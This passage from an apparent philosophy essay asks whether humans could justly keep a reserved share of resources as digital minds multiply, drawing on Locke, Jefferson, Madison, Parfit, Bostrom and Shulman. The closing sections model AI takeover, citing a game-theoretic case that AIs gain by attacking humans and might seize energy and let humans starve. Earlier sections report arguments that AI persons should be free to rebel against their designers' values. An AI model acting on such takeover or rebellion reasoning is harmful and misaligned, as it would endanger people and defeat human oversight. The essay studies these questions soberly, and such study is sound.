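Locke's account of labour also implies that the human claim weakens over time. He credits labour with nine tenths of the value of useful things, or even 99 hundredths, and he counts indirect labour, so the value of a loaf includes the work of the people who trained the oxen and dug the iron for the plough. At first, nearly all the labour behind a digital economy would be human. But machines wear out, and if digital minds build the replacements, the human contribution soon becomes a tiny part of what exists. To share in later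 growth, humans have to own capital and reinvest the returns, as any investor does.

Locke counted the work of the person who trained the oxen as part of the labour behind a loaf of bread. His example suggests that the builders of the digital economy include the hundreds of millions of people whose text, pictures and code AI developers have used to train their systems. Most of these people received no payment, and unlike the ox trainer, they never sold their part. They may have a good claim to compensation, but it would be largest for those who wrote the most, and more than two billion people are still offline. Many contributors are also dead. Having built the digital economy therefore supports large claims by some humans and none by others, and a digital mind that helped to build a later part would have the same kind of claim.

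### Legitimate expectations

People plan their lives around what they own or have been promised. A couple may take out a mortgage or have a third child because they expect their savings to keep their value, and it seems unfair to change the rules after they have committed themselves. An English health authority promised Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, a home for life, but later decided to close the building. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise, although closing the home would have saved money for other patients.

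Relying on an expectation does not make it fair. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament gave slave owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, partly because they had bought people under laws that allowed it. The people they had enslaved got no money and had to keep working for them several more years. Humans who had planned their retirement around the unpaid work of digital minds with human-like interests would have a similarly bad claim.

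Even good expectations cover only what people plan for. Someone aged 60 expects a house, a pension and medical care, and perhaps to leave something to their children. Nobody has planned their life around receiving 4.8 billion stars. Expectations therefore support a claim to a secure living standard, with ordinary improvements, better than a claim to a percentage of whatever digital minds produce.

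Governments can also end expectations by giving notice. A British law of 1995 raised women's state pension age from 60 to 65, starting in 2010. Fifteen years is a reasonable warning for human retirement plans, but a digital population that doubled monthly would double 180 times in that time. Digital minds would form expectations too. If they had lived for fifty years under a rule that gave them 90% of resources, a later government could not fairly cut their share to 80% without considering their plans.

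### Providing for the minds one makes

A person who creates a new claimant is in a different position from a neighbour who had no part in the decision. In *Equal Justice* (1991), Eric Rakowski argues that parents should provide their children's fair shares from their own resources. Parents choose to have children, and he asks what right they have to reduce everyone else's fair share by that choice. If children arrived by chance, their arrival would be bad luck for which nobody was responsible, and everyone should help to provide for them.

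Casal and Williams (2004), in *Equality of resources and procreative justice*, also defend a version of this view, which they named "Parental Provision". In a 1995 paper, they had argued that justice may require parents to pay for the costs that having children imposes on others, but does not necessarily entitle them to payment for the benefits.

Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, quotes an argument from Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne. Two people each have 30 units of resources. If one uses up 20, that person cannot claim half of the remaining 40, because each was entitled to an equal share at the start, not to a new equal share each time someone uses some. Steiner and Vallentyne think it equally implausible for someone who creates a third adult to claim that all three are now entitled to 20.

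This reasoning does not require the parties to be human. *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (Vallentyne 2002) says that the issues are basically the same for any being with moral standing, including animals created in a laboratory. Vallentyne assigns the duty to whoever voluntarily brings a being into existence, so somebody cloned against their will has no special duty to the clone. By the same rule, a thief who scanned a woman's brain and ran the copy would have to provide for it, and a company that manufactured minds would have to pay for them, whatever the minds were like.

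### One agent makes ninety copies

Ten agents each hold 10 units of resources. They may be humans, digital minds or a mixture. One of them makes ninety copies of itself, and total resources stay at 100 units.

| Arrangement | Each of the nine others has | The copier and each copy have | The copier and its copies hold together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 10 | 10 (no copies yet) | 10 |
| Equal division among all 100 | 1 | 1 | 91 |
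| Copier's tenth divided among 91 | 10 | 0.11 | 10 |

Under equal division, the nine others each lose 90% of what they had through no action of their own. More generally, if n agents start with equal shares and one makes m copies, each other agent's share falls from 1/n to 1/(n + m). If the copier instead provides for its copies from its own share, the other agents keep 1/n each, while the copier and its copies get 1/(n(m + 1)) each.

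Equal division also gives the other nine a reason to copy, even if they only want to keep their shares. If all ten make ninety copies, there are 910 agents with 0.11 units each. Each original and its copies again hold a tenth of the total, but each individual is as poor as under the rule that makes a copier provide for its copies from its own share.

Vallentyne uses almost the same case to defend the duty to provide. Without that duty, a person could create "millions through cloning" whose lives were barely worth living, and equality would require everyone else to give up resources until they were nearly as poor. He finds it grossly implausible that anyone is permitted to do this. But in the first section of his argument about these costs, he says that the procreators or other people must bear them, not the child.

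This makes the last row of the table look less attractive. The copier gives up most of its share, falling from 10 units to 0.11, but each copy also has 0.11 while its neighbours have 10. If every new agent is entitled to a full share of 10, the copier has enough for only one copy, and must give up everything it owns to make it. Making the other 89 would be unjust from the start. Olsaretti draws the same conclusion for human parents where resources cannot grow. If they cannot give a child a fair share from their own resources, the rule forbids them to have the child.

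The limit would be less strict if the copier could invest first. The philosopher Bruce Ackerman, whom Olsaretti cites, imagines a million people on a spaceship with a million grains of a valuable substance. They may have two million children if they invest well enough to have two million grains when the children grow up. In the ten-agent example, if a copier's 10 units grew by 30% a year, after about 17 years it would have enough to give itself and ninety copies 10 units each. But if everyone else's holdings grew as fast, 10 units would by then be a small share, and a rule that guaranteed newcomers equality would still stop most of the copying.

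### Copies that did not ask to exist

Suppose a mind with 10 units makes 90 copies of itself and divides the units equally, leaving each with about 0.11. The copies could fairly say that they had broken no rule. But if a mind needs 0.5 units to keep running, the group would need 45.5 units, so most of the copies would have to shut down because of a decision the copier made.

One reply is that the copies did make the decision to copy. An exact copy wakes up remembering that it chose to make ninety copies, and may remember knowing that it would probably be one of them, whereas a human baby has no such memory. But this reply works only for minds that copied themselves and understood what they were doing. A mind that a company designed and started doesn't remember making such a choice, and neither does a copy that someone made from a stolen file.

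Vallentyne holds that the only special duty creators owe their offspring is to make sure the offspring's lives have at least zero value for them. This partly supports the view that a copy has no complaint if its life is worth living, because it would otherwise not exist. But he also holds that everyone has a strong general duty to make life prospects more equal, including those of newcomers. So he would not leave the copies with 0.11 units. He would require the copier to raise their prospects as far as it could from its own resources, and others might have to provide the rest.

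Olsaretti makes a similar point on behalf of a view she rejects. Supporters of Parental Provision can agree that others must provide for children when parents fail to, since neglecting a child is worse than being unfair to a non-parent. In the example, the nine others would have to contribute 35.5 units, or about 3.9 each. They would keep 6.1 each, compared with 1 under equal division, and could demand repayment if the copier or its copies ever earned more than they needed.

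This rescue protects the nine only if copying stops. After 190 copies, supporting everyone at 0.5 units would use all 100 units and leave the nine at the same bare minimum. The rule therefore has to apply before copying. A required deposit of 0.5 units per mind would let the copier support itself and 19 copies without any contribution from the others. If an illegal copier evaded the deposit, the others should still rescue the copies.

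### When newcomers produce something

The example treats resources as fixed. That suits land or sunlight, but ninety skilled workers might produce a great deal. If each copy adds 10 units, the total rises to 1,000 and equal division still gives everyone 10, although the share held by each of the nine falls from 10% of the total to 1%.

Olsaretti argues against Parental Provision on the ground that most of what people want to divide is produced by cooperation, which depends on somebody raising the next generation. A childless person who complains about the cost of children usually expects to live later on what other people's children produce. To complain consistently, that person would have to compare their position with one in which other people's children brought them neither benefits nor costs. Since few parents would make anyone worse off by that standard, Olsaretti thinks Parental Provision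 would allow almost unlimited population growth.

The duty to provide therefore protects a fixed amount for humans much better than a fixed fraction. Humans can object if copying takes away land and wealth they would have had without it, but they cannot so easily demand 10% of an economy that copies have made a thousand times larger while refusing any of the cost of supporting the copies. Arneson, in *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?*, argues that people who benefit from other people's children have a duty of reciprocity to the parents. Casal and Williams would answer that nobody has to pay for benefits they did not request. This is a good defense for a farmer who never wanted a digital economy, but a weak one for someone who has claimed a tenth of its output.

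Olsaretti's other objection is that the rule changes who owes what to whom. *Children as public goods at what cost* describes creating children as creating "costly entitlements" that parents or society must meet. If the duty falls on parents alone, citizens no longer share one another's fate, and each person's claim to a fair share is a claim against their own parents. Rich humans could use this to reject the claims of poor digital minds, but a century later rich digital minds could reject the claims of poor humans on the same grounds.

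All of this assumes that the agents started with fair shares. Thoma (2012) considers luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be equally well off except for differences that come from choices they are responsible for. This view seems to imply both that children should have equal prospects and that parents should pay for them, but Thoma argues that this demands too much of parents in a society that is already unjust. Vallentyne would compensate people who start with poor prospects, which would help them meet the costs of having children. The first digital minds might start with nothing, as the property of a company. Humans could not fairly tell such a mind to provide for its copies out of its own share if it had never received one.

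### Newcomers and changed circumstances

Hillel Steiner's *An Essay on Rights* (1994) argues that early arrivals could not have owned the natural world outright. Nobody made land, minerals or sunlight, so Steiner gives each person an equal claim to the value of these resources. Those who hold more than an equal share must pay into a fund that compensates those who hold less. Newcomers also have a claim, so a human who bought land a century ago would owe more as more newcomers arrived.

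How much income this would cost humans depends on how much of the world's income comes from natural resources. With 100 digital minds for every human, humans would be entitled to 0.99% of those resources. If resources account for 5% of all income, as they do now, and humans own everything else, humans would still receive just over 95% of all income. If resources eventually account for nearly all income, as Trammell and Patel expect in an economy close to its physical limits, humans would receive about 1%. Steiner also holds that the dead cannot leave property to anyone, so what they owned returns to the common pool. Humans would keep adding to that pool as they died, while digital minds might never die and so never add anything.

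Steiner's later argument with Vallentyne about the 60 units limits this problem. If someone who creates a new adult cannot demand a further equal share for all three, a digital mind cannot multiply its family's claim on nature by copying itself. Independent newcomers would still share in nature's value, but people who made new minds would have to cover the cost. These rules treat a digital mind that never copies itself exactly as they treat a human without children.

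Jeremy Waldron's objection applies to manufactured property as well as land. In "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), Waldron describes groups on a savanna who each hold a water hole. While there is plenty of water, each group may keep the others out. If an ecological disaster then dries up every hole but one, the group that owns it must share, even though it acquired the hole fairly. Whether a holding is just depends on the circumstances, so an entitlement can end when they change.

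By this reasoning, holdings that were fair among eight billion humans might be unfair among a trillion minds. But nobody chooses a drought. Suppose instead that one group deliberately grew a hundredfold and drank its own waterhole dry. The other groups should still let thirsty children drink, but it is much less clear that they must give the first group an equal share in owning their waterholes, especially if it plans to keep growing. The duty to provide for one's own creations is the best answer to Waldron when copying has caused the shortage. It does not answer him when a natural disaster caused the shortage, or when the makers are bankrupt and the new minds are about to shut down.

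Waldron was mainly concerned with old injustices, such as settlers' seizure of indigenous land. He argues that a taking that was wrong at the time may become a just holding if later conditions would have required the owners to share anyway. That should worry humans, since a digital population that seized their property could argue a century later that it now needed the property. Waldron recognises that this might tempt people to take land and wait. He replies that only a real change in circumstances, not the passage of time alone, can make a wrongful holding right.

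### Starting with an equal share

Because these grounds protect holdings, they protect large owners most and people without property hardly at all. A billionaire could use all of them, while a labourer with no land or shares could use only the expectation of continued public support, or a claim like Steiner's to a part of nature. A digital mind with a successful business would have a stronger claim to keep its wealth than most humans would have to receive any. A human share reserved on these grounds therefore has to begin with a transfer to every human. Prior ownership alone cannot justify that transfer, and existing owners would have some reason to resist it.

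The transfer could include digital minds. The world's private wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, or $60,000 per living human. If governments divided it equally when there were a million original digital minds, including them would cost each human about $7. If governments waited until there were 83 billion originals, an equal division would give humans only 9% of the total.

After an early division, copies would draw on their maker's portion, and companies that built new minds would have to endow them. Later copying could not reduce a human's original portion. The owner could still spend it, lose it in a bad investment or fall behind digital minds that saved more, and none of the four grounds would entitle them to get it back. The rule would also apply to human parents, so children in large families would start with less unless their parents had saved enough to make up the difference.

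## Whether a share can bind minds that did not yet exist

Humans and digital minds could agree on a division most easily while there are few digital minds, but almost everyone the agreement later binds would then have had no part in making it. If a population of one million digital minds doubled every month, as in the earlier illustration, those created after the agreement would make up more than 99% of everyone living under it after 20 months.

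Every old constitution has this problem to some degree. Nobody alive today voted for the American one, for example, but a child born in the United States eventually gets the same vote as everybody else. Under a human share, new digital minds always give up resources and influence to humans, including new humans.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought not, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and keep the profits without damaging it or using it up. In his example, two French kings borrow so much from lenders in Genoa that the interest equals the entire rent of France. He argued that the next generation need not surrender the country to the lenders, because its right to the soil comes from nature, not from the people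 who ran up the debt.

Jefferson then worked out how long an agreement could last. From a French table of ages at death, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would die within 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer would be an act of force instead of right. He thought a power of repeal was no substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in place after most people have turned against it. He wanted each generation to be free to end hereditary privileges, perpetual monopolies and permanent gifts of land to the church, all of which have something in common with a permanent human share.

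His rule gives no clear answer for digital minds. He assumed a constant population, in which the survivors make up exactly half of all living adults when half of the original adults have died. In a growing population, these two things happen at different times. If only deaths matter and nobody dies, the agreement never lapses, even though newcomers in the example above outnumber the founders just after month 13. Once nearly everyone is digital, the people who pass a law become a minority about a month after passing it.

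A digital generation might also be short because digital minds might not last long. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure could lead owners to delete outdated minds very often and run newer ones on the same hardware. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human also lives through about 19 years in a week.

If the human share expired every week, someone who lived to 80 would depend on about 4,200 renewals. Even if each renewal had an independent 99.9% chance of success, the share would have only a 1.5% chance of lasting that person's lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman similarly worry that if wars, revolutions and expropriations came as often as they have in the past, but on a digital timescale, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable" peace and social protections.

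Jefferson was objecting to rule by the dead, but most founders of a human share would still be alive while hundreds of digital generations came and went. Digital minds would instead object that a small living minority was binding a large majority. The idea of a usufruct also limits the majority. A digital generation that lasted three weeks could use the Earth but would have no right to cover all the farmland with hardware and leave humans nothing to eat.

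### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of February 1790, Madison answered that nature gives the living a title only to the earth in its natural state, and that they owe something in return if they benefit from improvements the dead made. Some debts, such as those incurred to repel an invasion, serve people not yet born as well as the living, and Madison suggested that the United States' debt at the time might mainly benefit posterity. He thought fairness required only that a generation not owe more than it received.

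Digital minds would inherit a great deal, including power stations, chip factories and mathematics. Suppose humans handed over all the world's private wealth, roughly $500 trillion, in return for 5% of its value a year, or $25 trillion. A claim to 10% of output would exceed this once the economy was 2.3 times its present size, and a claim to 0.01% would exceed it at about 2,300 times. A higher interest rate, or charging for human knowledge as well, would raise both thresholds. But Madison's argument gives humans no claim to distant stars, since nobody has improved them.

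Madison's practical objections are more useful to humans. He wrote that if property law lapsed at regular intervals, people who gained from the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and shrewd people would profit at the expense of the rest.

Hong Kong offers a partial test of this prediction. Britain held most of the territory on a lease that ended in 1997. By the late 1970s, developers and lenders worried that land titles could not run past that date. Property prices and the currency fell sharply in 1982 and 1983 while Britain and China negotiated, although high interest rates also played a part. Humans might do worse than Hong Kong's landowners, because at every renewal they would face negotiators much shrewder than they are.

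Madison also thought that people tacitly assent to the laws they live under unless they explicitly object. Otherwise, he argued, even majority rule would have no basis, since newcomers never agreed to be bound by majority decisions. But silence is weak evidence of consent when someone has no real chance to object. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. A digital mind is in much the same position if it runs on somebody else's hardware and the owner may delete it next week.

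### Minds that would not otherwise exist

Supporters of a human share could say that digital minds owe their existence to it. If humans would have banned digital minds without this guarantee, a digital mind with a good life seems to have no grounds to complain about the share.

This argument relies on the non-identity problem, which became well known through work by Derek Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka in the early 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. In one of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its resources quickly, which lowers living standards a few centuries later. The policy also changes whom people meet and when they conceive, so eventually everyone alive is someone who would not have existed if the community had conserved. Three beliefs then conflict:

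- An act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody.
- Giving someone a flawed life that is still worth living is not bad for that person.
- Using up the resources was wrong.

Many philosophers think an act can be wrong without being bad for anyone. In *Against Willing Servitude*, a paper on designing AIs that want to serve, Bales (2024) notes that breaking a promise can be wrong even if nobody ends up worse off. The same is true of changing your wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because you think she should eat something healthier.

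Bales also uses Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child might be better off enslaved than never existing, but the couple still act wrongly. Bales explains this with Doran Smolkin's account, which holds that we wrong people if we create them without some of the central goods that anyone needs to flourish, and that autonomy is one of these goods.

So even if digital minds have lives worth living, that would not by itself justify whatever terms humans set. But a 10% human share is very different from slavery. It reduces what a digital mind would have under an equal division by a tenth, and a mind with full legal rights could still have every good that Smolkin's account requires.

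The non-identity argument is also weaker for digital minds than for Parfit's future people. Kavka called human existence "precarious" because a slight change in timing produces a different child. But an operator could start the same stored mind under a 10% human share, a 0.01% share or none. That mind can say it could have existed on better terms, unless humans would have refused to allow them. In that case, humans were the reason it had no better alternative. Similarly, Kavka's couple, who conceive a child to sell into slavery, could have had the child and kept it.

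The argument works better where the share affects how many minds exist. If total income is fixed and builders keep adding minds until each earns only its running costs, a 10% human claim leads builders to make 10% fewer minds. The claim leaves the minds they do build as well off as they would have been without it, and a mind that was never built has no complaint.

### What a later mind could reasonably reject

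Terms might also be fair to people who never agreed to them, if those people could not reasonably reject them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. His test compares people's complaints one at a time, so a small burden on each of a trillion people does not outweigh a severe burden on one person.

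A digital mind that is already running might earn just enough to pay for its electricity, about $390 a year. A new 0.01% levy for humans would cost it 4 cents a year, which would buy 53 minutes of running time. If some humans would starve without the levy, the mind could not reasonably reject it. A 10% levy would cost it $39 a year, which would buy about five weeks of running time.

Whether that is reasonable depends on the size of the economy. If output were ten times today's, 0.01% of it would give each human $13 a year, while 10% would give $13,000. Humans who had no other income could fairly insist on the 10%. If output were 10,000 times today's, 0.01% would be enough to provide the $13,000. Humans who still took 10% would have $13 million a year each, and a mind that lost five weeks of its life to pay for this could reasonably object. At 30% growth, the economy would go from ten times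 today's size to 10,000 times in 26 years. A percentage that passes the test when humans adopt it may therefore fail well within a human lifetime. (If every digital mind were rich too, both sides would be complaining about luxuries, and Scanlon's test would settle very little.)

Other philosophers imagine people choosing rules without knowing who they will be. If someone has an equal chance of being any mind, and well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the best choice is an equal division per head. With 100 digital minds for every human, humans would get 0.99%, and further copying would dilute that share as before. John Rawls, who made this kind of thought experiment famous, thought people would instead choose rules that made the worst-off group as well off as possible. Those rules would favour a guaranteed minimum, perhaps a generous one, but would not reserve a tenth of everything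 for people who are already rich.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. A mind that would have agreed to a human share has not promised anything. Its hypothetical agreement can help show that the terms are fair, but it gives the mind no reason to keep to them once they stop being fair.

### Minds built to agree

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could get actual agreement by creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the human share and would design their successors to want the same. To judge this, they ask what we would think of doing something similar to children. Most people accept that parents teach their children to respect their elders, but far fewer would accept parents altering their children's genes so that the children always voted to protect their parents' pensions.

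Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between designing digital minds and genetically engineering people. Parents can leave their children's genes alone, but a programmer has to train a mind on some objective, may have no obvious default, and might as well pick one with good results. A genetically engineered person might also have buried wishes that clash with the implanted one, leaving them guilty or frustrated. Designers of a digital mind might be able to add respect for humans with a "light touch" that caused no inner conflict and did not interfere with the mind's other plans.

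In *The Future of Human Nature*, Jürgen Habermas argues that children can look back on their upbringing, argue with it and reject it, but cannot do the same with an intention that somebody wrote into their genes before birth. He worries that people designed this way may find it hard to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as equals of the people who designed them.

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, is more concerned with the designers' attitude, since nobody chooses their own genes anyway. He thinks parents should accept their children as gifts instead of trying to master them. Metapsychology's review of his later book of the same name quotes the idea that humility teaches parents "to be open to the unbidden".

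The lack of a default is a fairly good answer to Sandel, because a programmer who refuses to make choices will not get any mind at all. It does not answer Habermas, because designers can still decide how much to leave open for the mind to settle later. Having to choose something also does not excuse designers for choosing whatever benefits them, just as parents who have to pick a school should not pick one because it teaches children to hand over their wages.

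Philosophers writing about AI servants disagree about how far it is acceptable to design what those servants want. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defends building robots that want to serve human ends. Pruss (2026) argues that nobody has a right to design another person's basic purposes, even the purpose of living freely. If Pruss is right, nobody should build digital persons at all, so the argument does not help in choosing between ways of building them.

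Bales takes a middle position, arguing that a desire can be a person's own even if it has an outside cause, but that creators impair a mind's autonomy if they shape it as a tool for their own ends. Bales is writing about minds that want nothing except to serve. A mind built to serve humans only partly could still be autonomous if it had many other desires and could revise them. By this standard, a wish to leave humans 0.01% of resources seems harmless.

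Humans would want a digital mind's wish to support the human share to be reliable. The wish gives them little security if the mind can reason its way out of it. But if the mind cannot, then on one account that Bales finds plausible, its designers have compelled it to have that wish.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, holds that any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression. He allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as if building a safe and aligned AI were the only way to save humanity. That exception might excuse designing minds to protect what humans need to survive, but it would not extend to protecting a human share as large as a tenth of the universe.

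### Whether engineered consent counts

Even if designing such minds is permissible, their agreement may not justify the share. Consent normally helps justify an arrangement because the person could have refused. If designers build minds that are 99% likely to accept a 10% share whether or not it is fair, the minds' acceptance is no evidence that it is fair. In a scene Schwitzgebel recalls from a Douglas Adams novel, a talking cow bred to want to be eaten recommends parts of its own body to diners, and its enthusiasm, if anything, makes the meal more disturbing.

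Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs that were engineered to give it. They also say that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate the creation of such minds or change "one person, one vote". A supermajority of AIs built to support the human share would be a clear example of the problem.

Designing minds to endorse the share could still do some good. Minds content with the arrangement do not suffer from resentment and are less likely to start a war over it. But humans would have the same reasons to make minds content with an unfair arrangement, so something other than their endorsement has to make the share fair.

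Designers could do better by giving minds a general disposition to keep fair agreements rather than a wish for humans to have a particular percentage. Minds with that disposition might defend a 0.01% human share but campaign against a 10% one. Designers could also consult minds that have not been given a preference for the human share. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind might approve or veto later changes to it. Designers could likewise save a mind before adding support for the human share, then ask the saved version whether it accepts the terms. If it refuses, the altered version's agreement should count for very little.

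### Permanent, renewable and conditional terms

Bostrom and Shulman warn against "making too many specific permanent choices early", particularly changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. This warning applies most strongly to designing minds that never question the human share. Writing the wrong share into a constitution is less dangerous, because people can still recognise the mistake and want to correct it.

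The warning also counts against having no human share. If digital minds claimed everything and humans died out, nobody could undo it, whereas humans could return resources they had reserved but not used. A permanent 10% share would remove a thousand times as much from later generations' control as a permanent 0.01% share, which would leave them 99.99% to decide about.

The main alternatives differ in what happens when nobody acts:

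| Terms | If nobody acts | Main danger for humans | Likely complaint from digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Share continues | A majority that cannot amend the rule may overthrow it | They can never correct a mistake |
| Expires unless renewed | Share ends | One lost vote ends it | They must keep paying until it expires |
| Reviewed at set dates | Share continues | Pressure or deception at each review | Long waits between reviews |
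| Conditional | Share continues while the conditions hold | Someone deliberately breaks a condition | Humans may deny that a condition has failed |
| Amendable with human consent | Share continues | Others may bribe or mislead human voters | Humans gain by refusing |

A review can give the living a say without the chaos Madison feared. Fourteen American states ask their voters, at fixed intervals of ten to twenty years, whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. If voters say no, the existing constitution stays in force. New Yorkers voted no by about five to one in 2017.

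Choosing an interval that suited both humans and digital minds would be harder. Humans might find 25 years reasonable, but a mind running a thousand times as fast would wait 25,000 subjective years. Digital minds could instead propose a cut to the human share at any time, as long as it took effect only after humans had years to prepare.

Attaching conditions to the human share can make it fairer, but can also create bad incentives. An agreement might reduce the share whenever some digital minds could not afford to keep running. A company could then trigger the cut by making millions of penniless copies, unless the agreement made the company pay for them first. Another agreement might end the share when no biological humans were left, which would give a ruthless majority a reason to bring that about.

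Requiring human consent for every change would protect humans from a hostile majority. But humans would seldom vote to receive less. Jefferson's objection to relying on repeal would then apply, because the right to change a rule is of little use if the people who benefit from the rule can block the change.

An agreement could let humans veto changes to a basic minimum, since a later mind could hardly reject a rule that keeps humans alive and takes almost nothing from it. Anything above the minimum would come up for review every 25 years, when a large majority of digital minds could cut the human share by up to half. A 10% share would take at least 250 years to fall to 0.01%. If everyone kept to the agreement, someone aged 30 at the start could be sure that the share would still be at least 2.5% when they turned 80.

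Both sides would have reason to spend the years between reviews building minds that would vote their way. Excluding those minds from the vote would punish them for what their makers did, so the original agreement would have to limit how many such minds anyone could build.

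## Whether a human share could be enforced

If digital minds ran the courts, the power stations and the police robots, they could ignore even a fair agreement with humans. Writing the human share into a constitution would not stop them, since a constitution works only while those it binds obey it or someone can force them to. Humans would keep their share only if digital minds had reasons to leave it alone, or if safeguards set up earlier could restrain them.

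### Why digital owners might protect human property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the reasons might be good enough. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by "ems", his word for emulated human brains, which do nearly all the work and multiply until their wages barely cover their running costs. Humans own the land, companies and patents that this economy grew from, so they can live on the returns like retirees.

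A 2016 Econlib review by the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's point that workers today do not kill retirees and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that workers rely on, and many workers have retired friends and relatives. Ems would not expect to become human, but they would have retirees of their own, who would be vulnerable in similar ways. Hanson therefore expects ems to hesitate to treat humans this way, as long as they share a legal and financial system with humans and still have social ties to them.

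Caplan summed up this future on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning that humans would enjoy the growing abundance Julian Simon expected, while population growth would keep most robots poor, as Thomas Malthus expected it to do to people. But when a few rich owners live among many poor workers, the workers may be tempted to take their property. If digital minds took everything humans own, other owners might fear they would be next, and all property might lose, say, 1% of its value.

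| Human part of all wealth | Digital wealth after the seizure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.9 times as large |
| 10% | 10% larger |
| 0.01% | 1% smaller |

In Hanson's scenario, humans start out owning nearly everything, so the temptation to take their property is greatest at the beginning. A share of 0.01% would not be worth taking even if doing so only slightly damaged confidence in property rights.

### Conflict turned into trade

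*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article, uses game theory to examine what could keep humans and AIs from trying to destroy each other. It considers AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals differ somewhat from ours, whether or not those AIs are conscious. Today's law treats such an AI as property. Its owner has reason to delete or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist.

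The model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either attack the other side or leave it alone ("ignore"). Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects four assumptions. A successful attacker gets the use of the other side's resources. Fighting destroys some of the resources at stake. Attacking is better than being attacked. A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Each player then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

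A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case. A right not to be deleted would not reliably help either, because humans would lose whatever AIs gained from it. Humans would have to leave AIs more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, and keep more than 3,000 themselves to have a reason to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Together these shares exceed 4,000, so humans can do both if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

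Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade. Trade can continue, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack, since war can happen only once.

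The argument is weaker than this total suggests. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. They also say that if the players valued later gains less than earlier ones, peace would generally just need more trades. But no number of trades is enough unless the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction x less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / x, which exceeds 5,000 only when x is below 0.06%.

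Trade must also have no known end. If digital minds could predict when humans would stop being useful, they could plan to attack then, and humans would have a reason to attack sooner.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace from Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded and which now have less interfaith conflict. They also cite an experiment in which giving randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. Both examples involve groups with similar abilities. The experiment is still encouraging, because shares can give people an interest in peace even when neither side needs the other's labour. Digital minds might similarly protect humans if part of their savings lost value whenever humans did badly.

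A reserved human share would require digital minds to give up whatever humans receive, much as a right not to be deleted requires humans to give something up for digital minds. Salib and Goldstein's reasoning implies that digital minds will probably break such a promise unless something else makes it worth keeping.

### When humans have nothing to sell

Humans might keep trading with AIs for a long time even if AIs became better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI that is short of chips might likewise hire humans to look after its computers and save the chips for work it values more.

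This depends on humans not needing whatever the AI is short of. Humans can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein say that if energy were the bottleneck, an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Even where humans can find work, it may be worth very little. If a digital mind can do a person's job and costs $390 a year to run, employers will pay the person about $390 a year. Someone who needs $10,000 a year couldn't live on that wage, though someone with a reserved share could accept it as extra income. If all 8.3 billion humans did so, their work would save digital employers about $3.2 trillion a year. To owners who can earn 30% on other investments, that yearly saving is worth about $11 trillion today.

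A 10% human share of the world's private wealth would be worth about $50 trillion, already more than the prospect of further trade would be enough to protect. A 0.01% share would be worth only $50 billion at first, but after about 20 years of 30% growth it would also be worth more than the trade. Humans could also sell land and minerals, but Salib and Goldstein note that this gives AIs a reason for peace only until they own the resources.

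After that, humans would have to rely on the cost of conflict. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a settlement that gives them a little more than that. If humans are weaker, let d be the fraction of resources that a war would destroy, and p the chance that humans win. Digital minds then prefer peace as long as

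human share < 1 − (1 − d)(1 − p)

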